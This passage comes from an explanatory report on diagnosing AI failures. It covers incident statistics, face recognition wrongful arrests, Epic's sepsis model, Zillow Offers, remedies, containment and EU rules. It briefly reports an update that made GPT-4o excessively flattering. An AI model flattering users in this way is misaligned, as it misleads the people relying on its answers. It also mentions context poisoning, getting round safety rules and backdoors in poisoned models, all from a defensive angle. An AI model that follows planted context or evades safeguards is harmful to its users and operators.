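Query-document distribution shift, a mismatch between what people ask and what the stored documents contain, accounted for 7.3% of the incidents. Context poisoning, in which someone plants text for the system to retrieve, accounted for 4.0%, and attempts to get round safety rules by manipulating the context accounted for another 4.0%. The records cover systems that broke, so they include hardly any malicious use. A system can help a fraudster write a convincing email without breaking in a way that would alert an engineer.

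These shares don't describe AI in general, because the study covered few companies, its open-source incidents came disproportionately from two popular frameworks, and requiring a documented cause excluded failures that nobody could explain. Two researchers coded the incidents and reached a kappa of 0.84, but only after two rounds of reconciling their differences, so the figure is not comparable with agreement between coders who never conferred.

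Engineering records are also incomplete. Paul and Nandy found that 51% of the incidents they studied were silent, meaning that the system kept passing its health checks while giving wrong outputs. Engineers took an average of 4.2 days to notice a silent failure and 12 minutes to notice a crash.

### Is use the main cause?

Press-based records suggest a very different mix of causes. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) coded 499 incidents from two public databases and found that 301, or 60%, involved a failure in how people used the system. Malicious use alone accounted for 198. Only 25 incidents involved poor-quality training data, and 19 involved adversarial prompting, in which someone words a request to make the system misbehave. In 6, the developer had failed to anticipate a plausible use.

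The "use-related" category is broader than hostile use. It includes 80 cases of undisclosed or unwelcome use, such as students cheating with a chatbot, and 23 of improper use, such as professionals not checking a chatbot's output. It also differs from off-label use, since a student's essay may be the kind of text the provider meant the chatbot to write. None of the 14 failure modes that Li and colleagues report is a distribution shift, so their tally cannot show whether shifts are rare.

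Reporting bias could explain much of the 60%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the press may over-report sensational cases such as deepfakes, and that companies have little reason to publicise faults they find in their own data or safeguards. A fake video of a politician is public from the start, whereas reporters may never hear of a silent failure. If use-related incidents were 1.5 times as likely to reach a database as the other 198 incidents, their true share would be about half, and if they were three times as likely, it would be about a third.

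The bias can also work the other way, because people hide unauthorised use of AI at work or in their studies, so databases may contain too few of those cases. Li and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, in which most of the harm was not malicious. That analysis also used public reports, so a general press preference for stories about malicious people cannot easily explain the difference. Generative systems may be more useful than other AI for deceiving people. But reporters may also find deepfakes more newsworthy than other kinds of misuse, and the two studies used different methods, so the comparison only modestly supports that explanation.

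The choice of sample can affect the recorded mix of causes as much as the coding does. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents, of which 43% were coded as malicious actors and misuse. When they kept only the 1,901 incidents involving a company with suitable filings to US regulators, that share fell to 8%, while system failures and limitations rose from 13% to 30% under the same codebook. One reason for the fall is that many reports of malicious use don't name any company whose filings the researchers could check.

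### One cause or several

Recording one primary cause per incident makes it easier to compare years, because the shares add up to 100%, and makes the coder commit to an answer. It also avoids counting the same fault more than once, which can happen with several labels. For example, an annotator might record one gap in the training data as a limited dataset, distributional bias and a generalization failure.

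If a database records only one cause per incident, its totals depend on which cause takes priority. Suppose that, of 100 incidents, 40 involve only an attack, 30 involve only a gap in the data, and 30 involve an attacker who exploited such a gap. The database will show 70 attacks and 30 data gaps if attacks take priority, or 40 attacks and 60 data gaps if data gaps do. Recording both causes gives 70 attacks and 60 data gaps, which add up to more than 100 because 30 incidents are counted twice, but this undercounts neither cause.

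Some incidents have no primary cause. When lawyers file court papers that cite cases invented by a chatbot, Li and colleagues record both the invention and the lawyer's failure to check. The harm would not have happened if either had been absent. Ezell and colleagues describe an OpenAI update in April 2025 that made the GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI thought the problem might have come from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. If so, naming any one of them as the cause would be misleading.

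It is better to record every factor the evidence supports, with a level of confidence and the supporting passage, and then derive a primary cause by a published rule. Readers who disagree with the rule could then apply their own. Allmendinger and colleagues already do part of this by recording misuse separately from risk type and releasing their labels with the supporting quotations. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a taxonomy's categories can be mutually exclusive without being too coarse to be informative. The clinics suggest that the categories in a single list of causes can't be, since "lack of robustness" covers the end of winter, the padded files and the job applicants.

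## Three failures with competing explanations

Listing every factor the evidence supports is harder when the people supplying the evidence are arguing over who is to blame. This has happened with wrongful arrests after face recognition searches, software that warns hospitals of sepsis, and Zillow's house-buying business. Each failure has at least three competing explanations and a missing record, which we can identify, that would help most in choosing between them.

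### The search that led to Robert Williams

On October 2, 2018, a man took five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. On January 9, 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for the theft. They arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours. He had been nowhere near the store. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) helped him sue the city. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* describes his arrest as the first publicly reported one to result from a false face recognition match.

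*Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (King, 2023), written for Williams's lawyers, reconstructs the search. The Michigan State Police compared one frame of the store's video with about 49 million photographs, including driver's licence photos and mugshots. Two algorithms each returned the 243 faces it scored as most similar. An expired licence photo of Williams was ninth on one list, and the other list had no photo of him. His current licence photo was also in the database, but neither algorithm returned it. An FBI system with its own collection of photographs returned no candidates.

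A state police examiner picked Williams from the 486 results, and a supervisor approved the choice within four minutes. A Detroit detective then showed a line-up that included Williams's photo to a security contractor, who had seen the thief only in the same video. She picked Williams. The detective wrote in the warrant request that "Face recognition came back with a hit."

### Unequal accuracy

Williams is Black, and Biometric Update reports that the ACLU attributed the failure to the technology's unequal accuracy across racial groups. NIST's tests confirm that accuracy is unequal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* summarises NIST's March 2025 results for false positives, in which an algorithm matches photographs of two different people. Among the ten best algorithms, the false positive rate was on average about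 23 times higher for people from West Africa than for people from Eastern Europe, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men.

The size of the gap depends on the algorithm. In one example from NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), searches for East Asian women produced false positives about 200 times as often as searches for European women. In another, the difference was no more than a factor of three. NIST says the gaps arise because developers have not trained their algorithms on diverse data or trained them to equalize false positive rates.

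The Federation of American Scientists finds the evidence on training data mixed. Algorithms from East Asia do better on East Asian faces and Western algorithms do better on White faces, as one would expect if training data were the cause. But some balanced training sets have not produced equal accuracy, and less balanced sets have sometimes produced less biased results. Companies keep their training data private, so outsiders cannot check. The chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation that the difference between racial groups in practice is a factor of about 1.5.

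Even a large gap would not fully explain the result for Williams. Many systems return only faces that score above a threshold, but King concludes that the Michigan State Police had set up theirs with no effective threshold. If the thief was not in the database, every face on both lists was wrong, and the same would have been true for a White thief. NIST puts the false positive rate of such searches at 100% for everyone. Unequal accuracy could still have mattered if the thief was in the database and the algorithms ranked other Black men above him.

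Unequal accuracy may be a better explanation for the pattern across cases. The Federation counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. But the number of false matches also depends on whom the police search for and whose photographs they hold. For systems that use a threshold and compare faces one pair at a time, NIST's approximation for each group is

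false matches = searches × false match rate × photographs of that group

In NIST's own example, women make up a fifth of a database of 100,000 people, and the algorithm confuses two women 100 times as often as two men. A search for a woman is therefore 25 times as likely to produce a false match as a search for a man. The number of false matches can also differ between groups when the algorithm is equally accurate for each. Suppose it confuses two people of the same group once in a million comparisons. If police run 400 searches for Black suspects against 200,000 photographs of Black people, they can expect 80 false matches. If they run 200 searches for White suspects against 100,000 photographs of White people, they can expect 20. A tally of arrests therefore cannot show how much of the disparity comes from the algorithm.

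### An image unlike the test images

King himself emphasizes the quality of the picture. Specialists measure the resolution of a face by the number of pixels between the eyes, and he estimates that this frame had 17 to 20. In one NIST evaluation, the average for each set of photographs ranged from 38 pixels for webcam pictures to 113 for mugshots. King knew of no large evaluation at 17 to 20 pixels. Vendors had told him that some algorithms could work with 35 if the lighting and angle were nearly ideal, but the man in the video wore a cap, stood in shadow and was not facing the camera.

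The face measured about 43 by 44 pixels. King estimates that commercial algorithms need roughly 70 to 90 pixels on each side, so the software would have had to enlarge the face by estimating the missing detail. At 80 by 80 pixels, it would have more than three times as many pixels as the original.

This is extreme covariate shift, because no one had tested inputs like this on a large scale. Much smaller changes also have large effects. The Federation reports that the best algorithm for matching mugshots missed a correct match about once in 30 searches when it compared kiosk photographs with visa photographs, up from once in 500 with mugshots.

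This explanation suits vendors. PBS notes that they often cite research showing that their systems are accurate when customers use them properly under ideal conditions. NIST, however, finds unequal false positives even with good portraits, so it rejects the idea that bad pictures are needed to produce them. It says poor pictures may widen or narrow the gap, depending on the algorithm, and that nobody has fully measured the effect.

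The two explanations can also overlap. Biometric Update cites a report that cameras often capture dark skin poorly, so a Black suspect's picture may be worse to begin with. The system could then be less accurate for Black suspects even if the developer had trained it on balanced data.

### A lead treated as an identification

The state police report that named Williams stated in capital letters that it was "an investigative lead only" and was not probable cause to arrest. Using it as an identification was therefore off-label use by the state police's own standard. The Federation says the police did not investigate Williams's alibi, and quotes James Craig, Detroit's police chief at the time, describing "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The ACLU also says the detective omitted facts from the warrant application that would have shown the match and the line-up were unreliable.

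*Peepers & Pixels* (2025) makes the general case for this explanation, arguing that police are meant to use face recognition to support an ordinary investigation, and that people who see it as a single point of failure leading straight to wrongful arrests misunderstand this. But the detective was not necessarily ignoring a rule, and the failure may have been the department's as much as the detective's. According to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), the Detroit police said that general policies on technology, identification and arrests guided officers at the time, and that the department wrote a specific policy on face recognition only afterwards.

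A human check also works less well than the warning on the report implies. The Federation cites studies in which people missed many of the errors that automatic systems make, because the same faces are difficult for both. A line-up has a similar weakness. An innocent person found by software is in the line-up because they look like the suspect, so a witness who picks them does not independently confirm the match. New York's police had a detailed protocol that treated matches only as leads, yet they arrested Trevis Williams after a victim picked him from a line-up. He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had first described.

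The most useful missing record in Robert Williams's case is the similarity score for his photograph. The software displayed these scores, but King did not receive them. If the score was far below the level the vendor recommended for a match, the result was weak evidence that Williams was the thief, and the fault lay with the settings and the people who read the list. If it was above that level, the algorithm made an error by its vendor's own standard. King suspects the score was well within the range of false matches, but says he cannot be definitive without the images.

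Engineers would need more than the score to tell unequal accuracy from the effect of the poor picture. They could search the database for 1,000 Black men and 1,000 White men known not to be in it, once with sharp photographs and once with the same photographs reduced to 18 pixels between the eyes. If examiners wrongly picked someone in 2% of the sharp searches and 30% of the reduced ones, for both groups, the picture would be the main cause of false leads. If they wrongly picked someone in 2% of the sharp searches for White men but 10% of those for Black men, the algorithm or the examiners would be treating the groups differently.

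On the present evidence, the poor picture and the lack of a threshold explain the false lead better than unequal accuracy does. Neither explanation accounts for the arrest, because properly checking his alibi would probably have prevented it whatever the software returned.

### Later arrests

Recent lawsuits mostly concern what police did with a facial recognition match. In July 2025, US Marshals arrested a woman named Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, suspected her of bank fraud there. The Federation says she had never been to North Dakota, spent nearly six months in jail and lost her home. McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, reports that she alleges the police treated the match as probable cause without other evidence. The police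 deny wrongdoing, according to *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face recognition software.

Lipps is White, so racial bias cannot easily explain her case. But NIST finds more false positives among women than men, so unequal accuracy may still have contributed. To find out, investigators would again need the picture, the list of candidates and the scores.

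Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he was not at the bank at the time. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in November 2026 to dismiss his suit, holding that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". According to the complaint, a match alone could not establish identity under the department's existing policy. If so, the detective had the rule that Detroit's officers lacked, which makes the police explanation stronger here than in Williams's case.

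Other plaintiffs blame a wider range of causes. Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, describes a suit over officers' training and their reliance on a match from a private security system. A Florida man who is suing several agencies blames flawed technology, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026). CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen such arrests in recent years, more than the Federation had documented three months earlier.

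### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic medical records software, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The model's AUROC was 0.63, which means that 63% of the time, a patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than one who did not. Guessing would give 50%. Epic's fact sheet had given 76% to 83%, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

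Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations. Sepsis occurred in 7% of hospitalisations. Out of every 1,000, about 180 had an alert and 70 had sepsis, but only about 23 had both. Roughly seven of every eight patients with an alert did not have sepsis.

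The hospitalisations ran from December 2018 to October 2019, soon after the model's release. The study therefore shows roughly how well the model worked for Michigan's patients when it was released, so a slow change in medicine is unlikely to have caused the failure.

Epic objected to the researchers' definition of sepsis. In a statement to Contagion, it said that they had cast "a wide net", which counted more people as possible sepsis cases and so produced more false positives. Counting more patients as septic would normally turn some false alarms into correct ones and increase the number of missed cases, so Epic presumably meant that the researchers had wrongly labelled people as septic. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, agreed that the definitions explained part of the gap but thought Michigan's was better. It used clinical criteria, while Epic's relied on billing codes, which Singh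 considered less precise.

The disagreement is about annotation shift, which can have a large effect. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, a study of a different, locally trained model, found that accuracy and advance warning time varied substantially with the definition of sepsis. This supports Epic's claim that the definition matters, but doesn't show that Epic's definition was right.

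### Warnings that came after the doctors

Another explanation is that the model did well in Epic's figures because it learned from what doctors had already done. Its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors often order because they suspect an infection. Suppose 100 patients develop sepsis, and doctors start antibiotics for 60 of them before the official time of onset. The model flags 10 of the 60 before the antibiotic order and the other 50 between the order and onset. It also flags 10 of the remaining 40 before onset. The model caught 70 of the 100 patients if an analyst counts every alert before onset, but only 20 if the analyst excludes alerts that came after an antibiotic order.

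The Michigan researchers removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* describes a later study at the same university, in which the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients received tests or treatment. If this explains the gap, P(x,y) need not have changed between Epic's data and Michigan's. Epic would have measured how well the model agreed with doctors, while Michigan would have measured how well it predicted sepsis before they acted.

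Epic's defence strengthens this criticism. The company told Contagion that clinicians will recognise many septic patients themselves, and that the model is meant to find the harder cases. The model should therefore be tested before clinicians suspect sepsis, which is when it performed worst.

### A harder set of patients

Sepsis may also have been unusually hard to predict in Michigan's patients. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters, in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. This is a distribution shift, and it could explain why published AUROCs for the first version range from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

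The best evidence on patient mix comes from the second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems, using the same definition of sepsis for all of them.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | Cases that began in the emergency department | AUROC, version 2 |
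|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 38.9% | 0.82 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 44.2% | 0.85 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 71.5% | 0.90 |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 60.3% | 0.92 |

The model did worse at the two systems that had only specialist referral centres, where more patients developed sepsis and more of them did so after admission. Four systems are too few to say which difference mattered. Michigan also lost more cases than the others to a rule that excluded patients who met the criteria within an hour and had no blood count yet.

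Wong and colleagues ran the old version silently on the same patients. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version beat it at every site. Both versions scored the same people, so patient mix cannot explain the difference, and something about the first version must have been worse. Wong and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: its use of antibiotics, its non-clinical outcome labels and its limited ability to generalise. The new version also performed better before doctors suspected sepsis, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90.

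The comparison is not perfectly fair to the old version. Epic's customers had tuned the new one on their own patients, and clinicians could see its alerts. The study counted orders for cultures and antibiotics as evidence of infection, and an alert might have prompted a doctor to place those orders. The alerts could therefore have helped make the new version's predictions look correct. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because the rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals switched.

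AUROC also depends on the unit of analysis. Wong and colleagues report 0.90 for Emory when they count each encounter once, but 0.76 when they count every prediction during a patient's stay. Two AUROCs are hard to compare unless they use the same unit.

The missing record is Epic's original test data, with the time of every score, every order and the onset of sepsis. Researchers could use it to rescore Epic's patients under Michigan's rules, changing one thing at a time. If the AUROC fell from about 0.80 to 0.65 when they removed scores made after a doctor's order, late predictions would explain most of the gap. If it fell only when they replaced the billing codes, the definition of sepsis would explain most of it. Any gap that remained under identical rules would be due to differences in the patients or in how each hospital records its data. As with the courier's parcels, the share of the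 gap assigned to each cause could depend on which change researchers made first.

A broader comparison makes it less likely that the sepsis definition is the only explanation. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* covers five of Epic's models and finds lower and more variable results in outside studies than in Epic's own figures. One of the five predicts missed appointments, whose definition leaves little room for argument.

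### Zillow Offers

Zillow, a US property website, began buying houses in 2018, planning to make light repairs and resell them within months. It had to forecast what each house would sell for and make the owner an offer. On November 2, 2021, the company announced that it would close the business, called Zillow Offers, and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million because it had bought them for more than it now expected to sell them for.

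Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the market, saying that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". House prices had risen unusually fast during the pandemic and were rising more slowly by the autumn of 2021, so a model trained on data from the boom could have predicted prices that were too high. This would be concept drift, because the same house would now sell for less than the model predicted. But two weeks earlier, when Zillow paused new purchases, it had cited a backlog of repairs and a shortage of workers. Its larger rival Opendoor kept buying through the same quarter without a comparable write-down, so the market may have contributed to Zillow's loss but did not make such a loss unavoidable.

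A second possible explanation is that sellers had information the model lacked, such as knowledge of a damp cellar or a noisy neighbour. Owners can accept offers that are too high and sell to someone else when offers are too low, so the company will buy too many of the houses it has overvalued, even if its valuations are right on average. This is a form of strategic behaviour, although the owners do not need to understand the model or intend any harm.

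Shareholders who sued Zillow in federal court in Seattle offered a third explanation. They alleged that managers had raised offers above the model's prices because Zillow was buying too few houses, in an effort known internally as Project Ketchup. They said Zillow had misled investors about this, and Zillow contested the suit. In December 2022 the judge let part of it proceed, finding those allegations specific enough but not deciding whether they were true. Zillow's purchases rose from 3,805 houses in the second quarter of 2021 to 9,680 in the third, which fits the allegation. But purchases would also have risen if the model had begun to overestimate prices, because more owners would have accepted the higher offers.

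All three explanations can produce the same loss. In the invented figures below, the company loses $20,000 on each house, ignoring fees and repairs.

| Cause | Model's forecast | Offer | Resale price | Price of similar houses whose owners declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower market | $300,000 | $300,000 | $280,000 | $280,000 |
| Better-informed sellers | $300,000 | $300,000 | $280,000 | $320,000 |
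| Managers raised the offers | $300,000 | $320,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |

To decide between these explanations, investigators would need a log of every offer showing the model's original forecast, each later change and who made it. They would also need the eventual sale prices of the houses that Zillow did not buy. If the company had kept only the final offer and the resale price, investigators could not tell whether the model was wrong or a manager had overruled it.

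More than one row may apply. If managers raised offers just as the market slowed, the higher offers would have left the company with more houses exposed to the slowdown. Without the log, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the $304 million each cause accounts for.

### Who gains from each explanation

Most of the people who explain these failures have something to gain from being believed.

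| Explanation | Who gains if people accept it |
|---|---|
| Face recognition is less accurate for some groups | Campaigners who want police to stop using it |
| The pictures were too poor | Vendors |
| Police treated a lead as an identification | Vendors, and plaintiffs who are suing the police |
| Michigan defined sepsis too widely | Epic |
| The model followed doctors' suspicions | Epic's critics and competitors |
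| Michigan's patients were unusually difficult | Epic, and hospitals that kept the model |
| The housing market became unpredictable | Zillow's managers |
| Sellers knew more than the model | No party to the lawsuit |
| Managers raised the offers | Shareholders who are suing Zillow |

An explanation can be true even if the person offering it gains from it, but the gain is a reason to look for other evidence. Vendors gain from blaming poor pictures, and the picture of the watch thief was poor. King established this while the other side was paying him $255 an hour. He also concluded that the software "did what it was configured to do", which helps the vendor more than it helps a campaign against the technology.

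The police explanation is unusual because opponents share it. Vendors, who want to protect their products, and plaintiffs, who want damages from the police, both say that officers relied too heavily on a match. Even the ACLU, which told Fortune (2024) that the technology is flawed and racially biased, wrote in its *First Amended Complaint* (2023) that the case showed the harm caused by "the misuse of, and reliance upon" it. This agreement supports the explanation, but less strongly than it seems to. A suit against a police department has to be about what the police did, so the plaintiffs would have had reason to stress police conduct even if the algorithm had been the larger cause.

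A party's actions can be better evidence than its statements. Epic publicly defended its first model, then released a second that, according to Wong and colleagues, addressed the earlier concerns about method. The release is hard to reconcile with the view that Michigan's definition was the only problem, although it isn't an admission, since companies update their products for many reasons. Singh criticized the first version but was also among those who reported that the second was better, so hostility to Epic is a poor explanation for his earlier findings.

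In Zillow's case, Barton had reason to blame the market and the shareholders had reason to blame him, but neither side had much reason to find out whether sellers had information the model lacked. A lawsuit can force a company to produce its records, but the lawyers will mostly ask for those that bear on their own claims. The sale prices of houses whose owners turned Zillow down are largely public, so anyone with a list of the declined offers could compare them with those prices.

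## What each diagnosis implies for repair and responsibility

The three explanations for Zillow's losses call for different remedies. Retraining the model on more recent sales would have helped only if a slowing market caused the losses. If sellers knew about damp cellars, the company needed to inspect houses before making firm offers. If managers raised the offers, it needed to limit who could override the model.

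The right repair can also differ when the data are identical. The company behind the pneumonia software could make it flag only the clearest cases. Suppose the software then flags 35 of the 50 summer patients with pneumonia and 16 of the 950 without it. Precision returns to 69%, but the software now misses 15 patients with pneumonia instead of 5.

- If the padded files were the cause and clinics always see 5% prevalence, the stricter setting might be a reasonable permanent choice.
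- If the end of winter was the cause, the company has to undo the change before January. With 200 cases in every 1,000 patients, the stricter software would miss 60 of them instead of 20.
- If the job applicants were the cause, the setting should stay as it was. The clinics should stop scanning the applicants, and a stricter setting would only miss more patients with a cough.

### Repairs and why they work

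| Diagnosis | Repair | Why it can work |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate or subpopulation shift | Reweight the old data, or collect more of the rare cases | The old answers are still right for each input or group |
| Label shift | Recalibrate the scores or move the cut-off | Each outcome still produces the same kinds of input |
| Concept drift | Collect fresh labels and retrain, or add a missing input | Some of the old answers are now wrong |
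| Annotation shift | Relabel the cases by one standard | The cases are sound and only their labels are inconsistent |
| Hostile use | Limit access, trace where data came from, close the weakness | The attacker loses the means of shaping the inputs |
| Off-label use | Restrict the system, test it for the new use, or withdraw it | Nobody has shown that the system suits the new use |

Reweighting gives each training case a weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x), where p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of its input in training and in use. If P(y|x) is unchanged, the weighted average loss on the old data equals the average loss in use:

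E_Q[ℓ] = E_P[w(x) ℓ]

If children go from 10% of a system's cases to 50%, reweighting gives each child in the training data a weight of 5 and each adult about 0.56. This makes estimates less precise. With 100 children and 900 adults, the weighted average is roughly as noisy as one based on 360 ordinary cases, because 100 children now carry half of the weight, which would normally be spread over 500 cases. Reweighting also can't help with a group that is missing from the old data. Cai and colleagues suggest it for small shifts and say that a company may need to collect and label new cases when it encounters inputs that were absent from the training data.

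Recalibration for label shift multiplies the old probability of each outcome by the change in that outcome's frequency, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

P_new(y|x) ∝ P_old(y|x) × P_new(y) / P_old(y)

Flagged patients at the clinics used to include 180 with pneumonia and 80 without. Pneumonia is now a quarter as common (5% instead of 20%), so the 180 becomes 45. Patients without pneumonia are 1.19 times as common (95% instead of 80%), so the 80 becomes 95. The corrected probability is 45 out of 140, or 32%, which matches what the doctors found. The correction makes the software's scores accurate as probabilities, but it doesn't make the software better at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

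Neither method helps with concept drift. The courier company's old records describe journeys over a bridge that has since closed, and reweighting them can't supply the new delivery times. Cai and colleagues describe two options, collecting new labels or finding an extra input that makes the old relation stable again. If the company records which routes used the bridge, it can keep its old data for every other address and collect new delivery times only for the affected ones.

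Bernhardt and colleagues write that relabelling may be the only effective remedy for annotation shift. Resampling, reweighting and new cut-offs can correct differences in population and prevalence because the same image would still get the same label in each group. They don't work when doctors call an image diseased in one group and healthy in another. A hospital could first have independent doctors relabel a random sample to see whether the problem is large enough to justify relabelling everything.

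After data poisoning, engineers need to know who supplied each record and when. They can then remove the suspect records and retrain from a copy of the model saved before it was trained on them. Further training of the poisoned model is riskier, because a backdoor may survive it. If the attacker instead crafted inputs to a finished model, engineers repair the system by limiting who can submit inputs and how often, and by fixing the weakness the attacker exploited.

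Fixing off-label use may not require changing the model. The hospital that extended its heart-ward alarm to four other departments could test it in each one, on that department's patients and for the decision its nurses make. It could then keep the alarm where it works and switch it off elsewhere.

Organisations often respond to AI incidents with something other than a technical repair. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,705 news articles about AI incidents and found an explicit response in 6,893. The paper assigned 23,994 labels, of which 9,629 (40%) were not covered by an existing taxonomy built from published safety frameworks. Its four new categories are restrictions on systems, legal enforcement, financial measures, and avoidance or denial. Journalists are more likely to report a lawsuit or a withdrawal than a reweighted dataset,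 so the true share of technical repairs may be higher. The tally also cannot show which responses worked.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Retraining on recent data is the standard repair for concept drift, but it can complete an attack if an attacker has planted false labels in that data. Suppose an email company retrains its spam filter every week on users' reports. Of 1,000 fake invoices, users report 900 as spam. A spammer then sends 4,000 similar invoices to accounts they control and marks them all as genuine, so the share reported as spam falls from 90% to 18%. An analyst who mistakes this for concept drift will retrain on the latest labels, and the filter will start letting the invoices through.

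Reweighting data can make a model worse if the labels are wrong. Suppose 80% of patients with a certain pattern on a scan have a disease, but doctors have missed it in half of the women who have it. The labels then show a risk of 80% for men and 40% for women. If women are a tenth of the data and the model cannot tell the sexes apart, it predicts a risk of 76% for everyone with the pattern. An analyst then reweights the data so that women, who were under-represented, count for half, and the prediction falls to 60%. If the hospital treats only patients with a predicted risk above 70%, it will stop treating anyone with that pattern, although their true risk is still 80%.

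Treating a distribution shift as an attack can block honest users. For example, a supermarket chain closes, and 10,000 of a bank's customers start buying groceries from a foreign website. Thieves are using 50 of the cards. If the bank blocks all the purchases, it stops the thieves but also 9,950 honest customers. The mistake is hard to discover from the bank's own data, because a blocked purchase leaves no record of whether it would have led to a complaint.

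Retraining can improve a system at a task it should not be doing. The company could retrain its pneumonia software on thousands of X-rays from job applicants, and precision might improve a great deal. But almost none of the applicants has pneumonia, so even a perfect model would flag almost nobody, and the clinics would still be exposing healthy people to radiation for no medical benefit.

### Containment before the cause is known

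People may be harmed while investigators are still looking for the cause. Microsoft advises responders to stop the harm first and to run the investigation alongside. At this stage, a step is safe if it reduces harm under every plausible explanation and someone can reverse it without losing evidence. Such steps include:

- saving a copy of the model, its settings and instructions, and the recent data;
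- stopping automatic retraining, so that suspect data cannot change the model;
- limiting the system to the people and tasks for which the provider tested it;
- passing decisions to staff, or returning to an earlier version that worked;
- slowing down requests, or temporarily blocking the inputs that cause harm.

The copy has to be made first because the other steps change the system. Going back to an earlier version can also help show whether an update caused the incident.

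Switching a system off is safe only if something can replace it. If a clinic has no doctor to read X-rays overnight, switching off the software would leave patients it would have flagged waiting until morning. The clinic might do better to keep the flags and add a warning that most of them are now wrong.

The company should wait before retraining, deleting suspicious records, permanently banning users or permanently moving a cut-off. Each of these steps commits it to a diagnosis and can destroy evidence that the diagnosis is wrong.

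Microsoft restricts access or blocks known bad inputs within the first hour, extends these measures to related cases over the next 24 hours, and then changes the model or its filters. It warns that block lists don't work permanently because attackers adapt to them. It also keeps monitoring after each step, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a chatbot gives a harmful reply to 1% of requests, a single test has a 99% chance of missing the fault. Engineers would need about 300 harmless replies in a row to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen below 1%.

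### Records to keep

Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping organisational records as well as technical ones, including design changes after release, safeguards, assumptions about risk, and who approved what. They also cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. So complaints are worth keeping along with logs.

| Record | Explanations it can separate |
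|---|---|
| Original inputs, before any processing | A changed population or a fault in the data pipeline |
| Model versions, settings and instructions, with dates | A software update or a change in the data |
| Who labelled each case, when and by what rules | Annotation shift or a real change in outcomes |
| The source of each record, and access logs | An attack or a natural change |
| Why each person or case reached the system | Off-label use or changed conditions |
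| Confirmed outcomes for a random sample | Concept drift or a change in the mix of inputs |
| The provider's manuals and advertisements from that date | A gap in the training data or off-label use |

Privacy law may require a company to delete some of this evidence. The EU's AI Act now lets providers and deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Article 4a, added in July by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), requires them to delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. After that, an investigator could not repeat the comparison between groups. A company can reduce this problem by keeping the totals, such as 40 errors among 1,000 patients in one group and 90 among 1,000 in another, provided the groups are large enough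 that the totals don't identify anyone.

### Which rules apply, and when

The AI Act puts most of its duties on high-risk systems. These include systems used in areas listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit, and safety components of regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The July amendments postponed many of these duties. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* attributes the delay mainly to missing technical standards.

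| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 10, 15 and 25, for systems listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles, for AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | 2 August 2026, although they may not bind anyone yet |
| Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 |

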